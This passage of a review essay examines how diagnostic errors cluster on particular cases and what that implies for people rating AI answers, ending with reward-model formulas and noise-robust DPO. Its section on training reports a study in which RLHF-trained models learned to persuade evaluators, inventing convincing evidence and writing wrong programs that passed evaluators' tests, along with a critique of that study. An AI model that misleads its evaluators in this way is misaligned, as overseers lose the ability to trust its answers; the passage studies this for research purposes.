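| Aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) | 3 | 3% |

The counts add up to 307, but Braun and colleagues give a total of 304 elsewhere in the article. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

If all eight cases had the same error rate, each would produce about 38 wrong diagnoses, with a standard deviation of about 5 (√(88 × 0.44 × 0.56)). Nearly all the counts should then fall within two standard deviations of the average, between 29 and 48, but four of the eight don't. A chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the counts and their average after dividing each by the variance expected from chance, is about 129, while a common error rate would give about 7. Even without the two most extreme cases, the other six vary so much that chance would produce a spread at least as wide only about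 once in 400 times. Differences between strong and weak students can't explain the spread, because every student worked on every case.

The test each case required explains part of this. The students almost always looked at the chest X-ray, the blood tests and the electrocardiogram, but they often skipped less familiar tests. Myocarditis could be recognized only from an ultrasound scan of the heart, and 19 of the 28 students who got that case wrong had missed an important piece of information. By contrast, only 10 of the 72 students who got the rapid heart rhythm wrong had missed anything important, so most of them had the evidence they needed.

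Qualified specialists also do much worse on some cases than on others. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight American states each read 60 breast biopsies, with one slide for each patient. Three breast specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide. The pathologists matched it in 75% of their 6,900 readings, but the rate depended heavily on the diagnosis:

| Reference diagnosis | Correct | Too severe | Too mild |
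|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 13% | Not possible |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | Not possible | 4% |

Differences between the pathologists were much smaller. Those who read fewer than five breast cases a week were right 72% of the time, and those who read 20 or more were right 80%. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, a study of radiology reports, also found that variation came mostly from the cases, and recommends that future studies add cases before adding readers.

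The pathologists could partly tell which cases were difficult. They matched the reference in 79% of the readings they were confident about and 60% of the others. Case-dependent error is easier to handle when people have some idea of where it will occur, but the mammogram study below suggests that confidence is a poor guide to shared errors.

### Which way the errors lean

Biopsies with atypia give the clearest evidence that errors have a direction, because a pathologist can err either way. About two thirds of the mistakes on these biopsies were too mild, although random mistakes might be expected to be mostly too severe, since two of the other categories are more severe than atypia and only one is milder. For ductal carcinoma in situ, about four fifths of the mistakes were too mild, but two of the other categories there are milder and only one is more severe.

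The lean is even stronger for skin biopsies. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used readings by 187 pathologists of 240 moles and melanomas. Three experts had agreed on one of five grades for each, from a harmless mole to a thicker invasive melanoma. The pathologists graded 41.6% too low and 6.3% too high. The set had more biopsies in the top grade than in the bottom one, which left more room for low readings. But low readings also outnumbered high ones by about five to one or more in each of the three middle grades, where both were possible.

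If pathologists lean towards milder or more severe diagnoses than a panel of experts, the panel may just draw the line somewhere else. When the three breast specialists first read the slides separately, 12% of their readings of atypia were more severe than their later consensus and 8% were milder. Nobody has shown that their diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than those of the pathologists they were judging. The mix of cases may also have contributed to the lean, because atypia made up 30% of the test slides but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. A pathologist who can't decide between benign and atypia will usually be right to choose benign at work, and may have kept that habit during the test.

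When people can name any disease, their errors have a direction if many of the wrong answers are the same diagnosis. Frey and colleagues presented five cases to physicians. In one, the patient had primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands raise blood pressure by making too much of a hormone. Of the thirteen physicians who got this case wrong, eight diagnosed ordinary high blood pressure and three diagnosed a pheochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour. Another patient did have a pheochromocytoma, and five of the eight wrong answers were atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that the tumour had caused. These numbers are small, but across all five cases, physicians who were wrong mostly diagnosed a common disease and missed the rarer underlying one.

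### When most people are wrong

More than half of the Munich students were wrong about the rapid heart rhythm, the tuberculosis and the collapsed lung. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, call a case "wicked" if the evidence tends to point people to the wrong answer, and "kind" if it tends to point them to the right one. Adding people helps with kind cases and does harm with wicked ones. Suppose that raters with the students' error rates voted between the correct diagnosis and a single wrong one:

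| Case | One rater wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uremia | 38% | 32% | 22% |
| Pneumothorax | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| AV-node re-entry tachycardia | 82% | 91% | 99% |

The raters in this calculation decide independently, but most of them make the same error on the rapid heart rhythm because the same evidence misleads them.

Only that case, which 72 students missed, can confidently be called wicked. If exactly half of all such students would miss a diagnosis, a sample of 88 would contain 44 who missed it, give or take about 5. The 45 who missed the collapsed lung are well within that range, and the 51 who missed tuberculosis could also be a chance result, but 72 is too many to be a chance result.

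*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, a study of mammogram readers, gives the usual condition for a majority vote to help, that each person be right more than half the time. This has to hold for the particular case being voted on, and a good average across cases doesn't guarantee it. The Munich students were right 56% of the time overall, but a vote between two options on the heart rhythm would almost always have been wrong.

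When raters choose among many diagnoses, the correct one can win the vote even if most raters are wrong, because the wrong answers may be split. Sixteen students recognized the rapid heart rhythm. If the other 72 had split as evenly as possible among five wrong diagnoses, none of these would have received more than 15 votes, and the correct diagnosis would have won. Thirty-seven students recognized tuberculosis, so it would have lost only if more than 37 of the other 51 had chosen the same wrong disease.

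Raters who compare two answers can't split their wrong votes in this way. In the chest-pain example, everyone who rejects the collapsed lung has to vote for the pulled muscle, even if they would have suspected a virus or a panic attack. But some people who would never have thought of a collapsed lung may recognize it when they see it described. So we can't infer from the students' error rates how many raters would choose the wrong answer.

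### How much pooled diagnoses improve

Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, measured how much it helps when wrong votes are split among different diagnoses. In Berlin, 285 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from a list of 20 diagnoses. The researchers then used a computer to form random groups and took each group's most popular diagnosis, breaking ties at random. Individual students were right 55% of the time on average, and groups of five about 77%.

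Two simple calculations help to interpret that gain. Both assume that each student has a 55% chance of being right on every case and that the students err independently:

| How the wrong votes fall | Accuracy of five students |
|---|---|
| All on the same wrong diagnosis, as in a vote between two options | 59% |
| Never twice on the same wrong diagnosis | 89% |

The real groups' accuracy fell between these two figures. Their wrong answers must have overlapped somewhat, but not nearly enough to make pooling useless. The upper figure is slightly too high because accuracy ranged from 36% to 78% across cases, and this variation alone lowers the accuracy a group can reach.

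Even on the hardest case, which only 36% of the students got right, the correct diagnosis was the most popular one. Larger groups therefore came close to perfect accuracy on all six cases. By contrast, in a vote between two options, 25 students who each had a 36% chance of being right would choose the correct answer only 7% of the time. Kämmer and colleagues point out that on a case where a wrong diagnosis is the most popular, accuracy would fall towards zero as the group grew. They had no such case, but they had chosen patients with typical symptoms, whom a panel of experts diagnosed correctly 94% of the time, so their study can't show how common misleading cases are in hospitals.

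*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) uses a much larger set of cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and students practise on teaching cases. In the study, 2,069 users worked on 1,572 cases, and each gave one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers combined the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top, and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the first three.

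| Group size | Right diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

Adding a second person raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and adding seven more raised it by only about another 11. When only the top diagnosis in the combined list counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time.

These gains are large, but smaller than they would be if users' errors were independent. In that case, if every user had a 62.5% chance of listing the correct diagnosis on every case, at least three people in a group of nine would list it 98% of the time. That would usually be enough to put it in the group's top three, provided the wrong diagnoses were scattered. The real groups missed it in more than 14% of cases.

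The true shortfall is probably larger. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, found that Barnett's team had counted different names for the correct diagnosis as the same answer but had not done so for wrong diagnoses. This artificially split the wrong votes and helped the correct diagnosis win. Kurvers's team used software to match names for all diagnoses in 1,333 of the same cases. Accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten. The starting figure is lower than Barnett's at least partly because the software accepted only exact matches with a medical dictionary. If errors had been independent and all cases equally difficult, at least three of the ten would have listed the correct diagnosis 91% of the time.

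The shortfall alone doesn't prove that users made the same mistakes. A group will fail on a case that hardly anyone can solve, even if every member gives a different wrong answer. These studies are therefore good evidence that error depends on the case, but weaker evidence that people make the same errors.

How much raters share errors also depends on who is in the group. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 cases from the same website. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician. The researchers attribute this to a tendency for models and people to make different errors. When a model's list didn't include the correct diagnosis, a single physician still named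 it in 30% to 38% of cases.

### Two more opinions on a skin biopsy

The skin biopsies provide a more direct test of sharing, because Piepkorn and colleagues know how often each grade was missed and in which direction. They formed every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same biopsy. The final grade was the one that at least two of them chose or, if all three differed, the middle one. The third column below shows what would have happened if the errors were independent and equally likely on every biopsy in the row:

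| Error | One opinion | Three opinions, expected | Three opinions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too severe, all biopsies | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Too mild, all biopsies | 41.6% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Too mild, moderately abnormal moles | 62.8% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| Too mild, thicker invasive melanomas | 27.9% | 19.0% | 26.0% |

Extra opinions halved the readings that were too severe but did not change the proportion that were too mild. They made readings of moderately abnormal moles slightly less accurate, because most pathologists already graded those moles too low.

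The most revealing results come from the thicker melanomas, where a vote among three pathologists barely reduced the error rate, from 27.9% for a single pathologist to 26% (95% confidence interval 21.6% to 31.2%). The vote would have cut the rate to 19% if the errors were spread evenly over these melanomas, and would have left it unchanged if every pathologist had missed the same ones. The actual rate is much closer to the second possibility, so most of the errors probably came from a minority of melanomas that most pathologists graded too low.

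When most practitioners disagree with three experts, the experts may be wrong. The breast study checked for this using the 17 of its 240 slides on which the specialists had initially disagreed with one another and their final diagnosis differed from the pathologists' most common one. Treating the most common diagnosis as correct on those slides changed the overall results very little.

### Asking the same person again

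If an error is partly random, the same person may not repeat it. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy again after six months gave the same diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia. The lean towards milder diagnoses was also strongest for atypia in absolute terms. An error can therefore be both random and directional.

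Repeated readings by the same expert don't reveal errors that experts share, though. Litvinova and colleagues show why with a simple model in which equally skilled experts each have a probability P of diagnosing a case correctly. The chance that an expert gives different answers on two occasions is 2P(1 − P), which is highest when the profession is evenly divided. It is 18% whether 90% of experts get the case right or 90% get it wrong, so experts are just as consistent when most of them are wrong as when most are right.

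The researchers tested this on 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The radiologists changed 21% of their diagnoses. As the model predicts, they were more consistent and more confident on mammograms where most of them agreed than on those that divided them, whether the majority was right or wrong. A second dataset, in which 13 physicians read X-rays of the spine, showed the same pattern for cases where the majority was right, but it had too few cases where the majority was wrong to be conclusive about those.

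So confidence can help find cases where people are guessing, but not those where most of them are mistaken. The physicians in Frey's study reported a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both when they were right and when they were wrong.

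## Whether the same errors appear when people rate AI answers

Students and physicians who get a case wrong often make the same mistake as their colleagues, and they can be as confident as when they are right. To infer that the same is true of people who rate AI answers, we have to assume that they lack the same knowledge, that rating an answer depends on that knowledge, and that they don't gain it from reading the finished answer.

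Most people without medical training lack the knowledge needed to rate answers that differ in their medical content, such as when one gives the cause as a pulled muscle and the other as a collapsed lung. Some developers hire physicians to rate medical answers. However, a finished answer may itself supply the knowledge that the rater lacks.

Even if all of this holds, raters' errors could still be random. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about chest pain, and 40 know the signs of a collapsed lung. If the other 60 toss a coin, about 70 people choose the right answer, but if those 60 all prefer the calmer answer, which is wrong, only 40 do. So missing knowledge leads to shared errors only if the people who lack it follow the same misleading cue. For the Munich students, that cue was something in the patient's history, such as taking an oral contraceptive. Raters also see how each answer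 is written, so they could share errors that medical students would not make when diagnosing a patient.

### Whether recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one

People can often recognize an answer they couldn't have come up with, so some diagnostic errors may not carry over to rating. The Munich student who couldn't remember which germ acid-resistant rods indicate would probably have recognized the right answer if it had mentioned tuberculosis. The student who saw "no hint" of a collapsed lung would have gained less, because an answer naming a collapsed lung would contradict what they thought the tests showed. Wrong answers also come with reasons, and a rater needs some knowledge to see the flaws in those reasons.

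A comparison of physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment gives the objection some support. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator read both answers to each question:

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| Advanced | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
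| Expert | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The beginner made almost the same choices as the expert despite reporting fewer errors. A rater can evidently choose the better answer without knowing everything that is wrong with the worse one. But these pairs were easy, since the expert preferred the physician's answer every time. Developers often ask raters to compare several answers from one model, and those answers may be much closer in quality.

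A direct test would have the same people diagnose a set of cases and, some weeks later, choose between finished answers to the same cases. The existing evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from people who judged one answer at a time.

### Where physicians disagree about AI answers

The largest set of ratings comes from HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer medical questions. Physicians read a model's answer and decided whether it met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a question, an answer and a criterion. The researchers fitted a statistical model that divides the variance of the judgments into three parts:

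| Source of variance | Share | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Physicians differed little in leniency. A variance share of 2.4% means that a physician's pass rate typically differed from the average by 6 or 7 percentage points. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer would therefore gain little by identifying the harshest and most lenient physicians and correcting for them.

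Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself, so its residual includes differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed about. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore attribute too much of the residual to the physicians when they interpret it as variation in how individual physicians respond to particular cases, plus momentary variation within each physician.

The disagreement rate shows roughly how much of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. Physicians said "yes" 77% of the time. If their judgments had nothing to do with the answer, two physicians would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed in 22.5%. The ratio of these rates puts disagreement about the same case at a little over 60% of the variance, and hardly any of that comes from some physicians being more lenient overall. About a fifth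 of the total variance is therefore in the residual even though the physicians agreed about it.

The remaining disagreement could come from lasting differences between physicians or from momentary variation in each physician's judgment. If one physician accepts an answer about chest pain and another rejects it, the second may always be stricter about chest pain, or may have been in a hurry and would accept the answer tomorrow. Researchers would need repeated judgments to distinguish these, but no physician graded a case twice, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary variation might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but this is a guess based on the pathologists who repeated only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia.

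Disagreement depended partly on the case. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, and in 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Disagreement was about as common (13.4%) where the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians can share an opinion on a question even when nobody knows the answer. The researchers could hardly predict disagreement from the text. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, they could use features such as length and wording to identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A more elaborate method based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

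None of these figures is an error rate, because HealthBench has no reference standard apart from the physicians. If both graders overlook a dangerous omission, the case counts as agreement. The data also can't show what people with less training would have missed, since everyone who graded the answers was a physician.

### Students and physicians judging the same material

For a comparison across levels of training, Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, had two physicians and two medical students judge the work of AI models. The models had looked at frames from videos of battlefield first aid, named the procedure in each, and picked passages from manuals and guidelines to answer questions about it. The four raters, all co-authors of the paper, independently judged 120 items, of which 88 stayed in the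 final dataset. The table shows how many of the 88 each of them rated correct:

| What they judged | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the procedure | 69% | 69% | 93% | 94% |
| Passage on official guidance | 74% | 91% | 95% | 76% |
| Passage on clinical reasoning | 59% | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| Passage on how to do the procedure | 68% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

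The students accepted far more of the procedure names than the physicians did, including 23 of the 30 that at least one physician had questioned. They also agreed with each other more closely, scoring 0.95 out of 1 against the physicians' 0.80, so selecting raters for agreement would have favored the students.

The physicians and students differed mainly in how often they admitted doubt. The physicians rated 20% and 23% of the names "unclear" and only 10% and 8% "wrong", while the students rated 3% and 1% "unclear". The physicians' doubts also clustered on cases where the procedure was only partly visible. Both of them accepted 44% of the names in those cases, compared with 82% when the procedure was clearly visible.

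These look like errors that depend on the case, lean towards acceptance and are shared by both students. But they are errors only if the physicians were right to question the dataset's names, and nobody established what the videos showed. Results from five other AI models weakly support the physicians. On average, the models chose the same name as the dataset 79% of the time when both physicians had accepted it and 65% when both had questioned it, but the confidence interval for this difference extends down to zero.

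The pattern doesn't hold for the quoted passages. One student was about as lenient as the more lenient physician, and the other was sometimes stricter than both physicians. Two students and two physicians are too few to establish how the groups differ in general, but the results do show that less training doesn't make people lenient about everything.

In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026), two stroke physicians and four medical students read reports of stroke procedures and answered multiple-choice questions about them. For each of eight questions, they read 20 reports on which an AI model and hospital staff had given different answers. Everyone correctly identified whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug. One first-year student scored 65% on whether doctors had put a stent in the neck artery. The lowest score,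 also from a first-year student, was 50%, on whether doctors had used a balloon to widen an artery inside the skull. Reports used several terms for that procedure, so a reader had to know that they meant the same thing.

The students' errors thus depended on the question, even though the text in front of them contained the answer. However, the scores partly measure agreement with the physicians. The team decided the correct answer by a vote in which each of the two physicians counted for 0.7 and the four students together counted for 0.8, so the physicians' answer was taken as correct whenever they agreed.

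### What laypeople make of inaccurate medical answers

Many raters have no medical training at all. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the team sorted these into high and low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 members of the public each read ten answers, without knowing who or what had written them:

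| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers slightly above the inaccurate ones, so their ratings contained some information about accuracy. But they rated the inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers. They may have been responding to clarity, since they reported understanding both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors' answers. The "low accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians had rated "maybe", so some of them may have been acceptable.

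In one of the other two experiments, 98 people guessed whether an answer came from a doctor or from AI and were right about half the time. In the other, 100 people read answers with randomly assigned source labels, which affected trust but little else. Knowing the source seemed to matter more to physicians. Three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them less accurate than the doctors' answers, whereas six others who didn't know saw no significant difference. This compares different people, but it suggests that experts can share a bias too.

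*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of chatbots newer than GPT-3, also found that laypeople were uncritical. Five physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers to those from Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople liked all three about equally. The laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand the more accurate the physicians judged them to be. With Gemini, laypeople trusted the more accurate answers more. Ease of reading can therefore mislead lay raters on some sets of answers, while their trust can be a useful signal on others.

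These ratings don't translate directly into preference labels. A rater who gives two answers four out of five each still has to choose one when they appear as a pair. The choice might reflect a difference in accuracy that wasn't visible in the separate ratings, or it might depend on which answer is easier to read.

### When people have time to check

Raters might do better if they could look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 British freelancers who answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each question's two possible answers were to be right. They revised their estimates after reading an answer by GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and again after researching the question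 online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. The participants scored 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On the 12 questions where GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose after the research. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research had some value. But many treated finding nothing that contradicted an answer as confirmation of it. One participant wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

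The suggestions may have failed partly because they were mediocre. Specialists thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers would help a non-expert find the error. Participants' accuracy also varied far more between questions than between people, with a standard deviation about three times as large in the researchers' statistical model.

An earlier experiment by the same team gave 192 people four questions each and let them talk to GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments got 73% right, and those who didn't got 69%. The model alone got 75%, which was significantly better than the group that didn't read the arguments but not significantly better than the group that did.

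Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often, and those who exchanged none did best. The researchers suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This would explain the good results even if no one caught the model's mistakes. It would also produce shared errors, because everyone who didn't know the answer would be wrong whenever the model was.

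Physicians make this error too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each, with help from a language model. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have.

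The results of these experiments apply most directly to people who approve or reject single answers, because participants saw one answer from the model and could defer to it. A rater who sees two conflicting answers from the same model can't do that, and the conflict is a sign that one of them may be wrong. The results also show that having a finished answer, even with 20 minutes of research, often doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

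### Whether training makes the errors worse

If raters share a weakness, training on their judgments might produce answers that exploit it. The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. For questions about long stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each. The table shows how often they approved answers that were wrong:

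| Task and training signal | Before training | After training | Evaluators whose overall error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models barely improved at the tasks. Evaluators reported that the trained models invented more convincing evidence, and the trained models' wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

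Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the training setup produced much of this effect. The reward models scored answers about stories without seeing the stories. The language model saw such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to be persuasive. Wen's team replied that real judges also lack the time to read everything, and that the missing information was deliberate.

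Chandna and colleagues reran the second of the three setups with the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score still didn't rise as accuracy fell. The original result was therefore fragile, and the missing text may not have been its only cause. They didn't rerun the other two setups or repeat the human evaluations.

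The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it affects the measurements of the evaluators much less. However the answers were produced, evaluators approved 30% to 47% of the wrong ones even before the training, and most evaluators got worse when the answers became more persuasive. The evaluators of the story answers had the text but not enough time to read it, so lack of time can have much the same effect as lack of expertise.

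### An untested hypothesis about distressed raters

Raters might also share errors because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who rate distressing material for long periods come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user immediately and give advice late. Unlike a lack of knowledge, this effect would change a rater's judgments over time.

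In the paper's model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With a fifth of the labels affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the shift. Raters with the same employer and workload might also give similar ratings, so each added rater would contribute less new information. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative.

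Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- A rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material.
- Trained models show the comforting style mainly when users write about trauma, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on those distressing subjects.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to the advice that follows it.
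- When a user hints at suicide, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a standard refusal.

The last four concern what models write, and a company could produce the same style on purpose. Only the first tests the raters directly, but it requires records of what each rater saw and when, which developers don't publish. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who compare AI answers. The psychological strain they cite is documented mainly among content moderators, who do a different job.

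## What the Bradley-Terry model and symmetric noise assume about errors

People who rate AI answers seem to err more on certain questions, and often in favour of answers that are easy to read. How much harm this does depends partly on what the training formula assumes about errors. Discussions of noisy preference data often treat two different assumptions as one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the worse answer more often when the two answers are close in quality. Under symmetric noise, a fixed share of labels are reversed, however far apart the answers are. Standard training uses the Bradley-Terry model without symmetric noise.

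### Where the Bradley-Terry formula comes from

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from three assumptions about how people judge:

- Each answer has a true score, r, which is the same for everyone.
- A rater perceives r + b, where b is that rater's own error about that answer, and picks the answer for which r + b is higher.
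- The difference between a rater's errors on two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. This is a bell curve centred on zero, with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve.

A rater therefore prefers A to B if bB − bA is smaller than rA − rB. If bB − bA follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the rater prefers A.

In the chest-pain example, suppose the answer recommending an X-ray has a true score 1 point higher than the answer blaming a pulled muscle. The 27% of raters who choose the pulled-muscle answer are those who overrate it, relative to the X-ray answer, by more than 1 point.

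The assumption that error differences are logistic can hold for every pair among three answers. Sun and colleagues point out that it does if the error on each answer follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for all answers. The error difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Adding two independent logistic variables doesn't give another logistic variable, but these differences aren't independent, because both contain the rater's error about B. Normally distributed errors lead instead to Thurstone's model of 1927, which has a similar curve.

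The Bradley-Terry model therefore already includes case-dependent error, potentially a lot of it. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, raters label 67% of random pairs correctly when the answers differ little, and 84% when the answers differ more or the raters are better at telling them apart.

In the Bradley-Terry model, error can depend on the case only through the score gap. Raters can't find one question harder than another if the answers are equally far apart in quality, and their errors can't systematically favor or disfavor calm answers. When real errors depend on something else, training fits them as differences in the score gap. If raters chose between the correct diagnosis and one wrong one, with the error rates of the Munich students, the best-fitting scores would put the correct diagnosis ahead by 3.3 for the narrowed heart valve, which 3 of 88 students missed, and by 0.5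 for uremia, which 33 missed. The gap would be smaller for uremia because the students found it harder to recognize, not because overlooking kidney failure is a smaller mistake than overlooking a narrowed valve.

### Adding symmetric noise

Symmetric noise acts after the rater has chosen, as if a faulty button sometimes recorded the opposite choice. Let P be the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A, and e the probability that the record reverses the choice. The probability of a label in favour of A is then

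P' = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

The first term covers raters who chose A and had their choice recorded correctly, and the second covers raters who chose B and had their choice reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model. Here e is only the error added by the noise. The full flip rate, measured against the correct answer, also includes the raters' own mistakes.

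With e = 0.2, ordinary Bradley-Terry training on each pair separately gives these results:

| True gap | Raters who prefer the better answer | Labels that favour the better answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 1.39 |

Without the noise, mistakes all but disappear as the gap grows, but with it, at least a fifth of the labels are wrong even when one answer is far better, so the learned gap can never exceed the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. The noise shrinks the scale but preserves the order, because the formula for P' simplifies to e + (1 − 2e)P, which is above one half whenever P is, as long as e is below one half. At e = 0.5, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

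The noise shrinks large gaps more than small ones, so the learned gaps no longer add up. Suppose A is truly 1 point above B, and B is 3 points above C. Training on each pair separately would put A 0.57 above B, B 1.22 above C, and A 1.32 above C. The first two gaps add up to 1.79, so no three scores can match all three gaps. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then finds the closest fit, giving more weight to the pairs that raters compare more often. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the order is still correct, and the fitted gaps are about 0.45 between A and B and 1.06 between B and C.

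### Conservative and robust DPO

Two early modifications of direct preference optimization (DPO) were designed for symmetric noise. Both use the DPO loss, L, a penalty that is large when the language model ranks two answers differently from the label. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO, from 2023, averages the penalties for the recorded label and its reverse:

Conservative loss = (1 − e) × L(recorded) + e × L(reversed)

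With e = 0.2, each label counts as 80% of a vote for the chosen answer and 20% for the other. This stops one mistaken label from pushing two scores far apart. But the labels already contain 20% noise, and the loss mixes in another 20%, so true score gaps of 1 and 3 shrink to about 0.34 and 0.68.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the second penalty instead of adding it:

Robust loss = [(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

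To see why this works, call the penalty for the rater's real choice L(choice) and the penalty for its reverse L(opposite). The record matches the choice with probability 1 − e, so the numerator is on average

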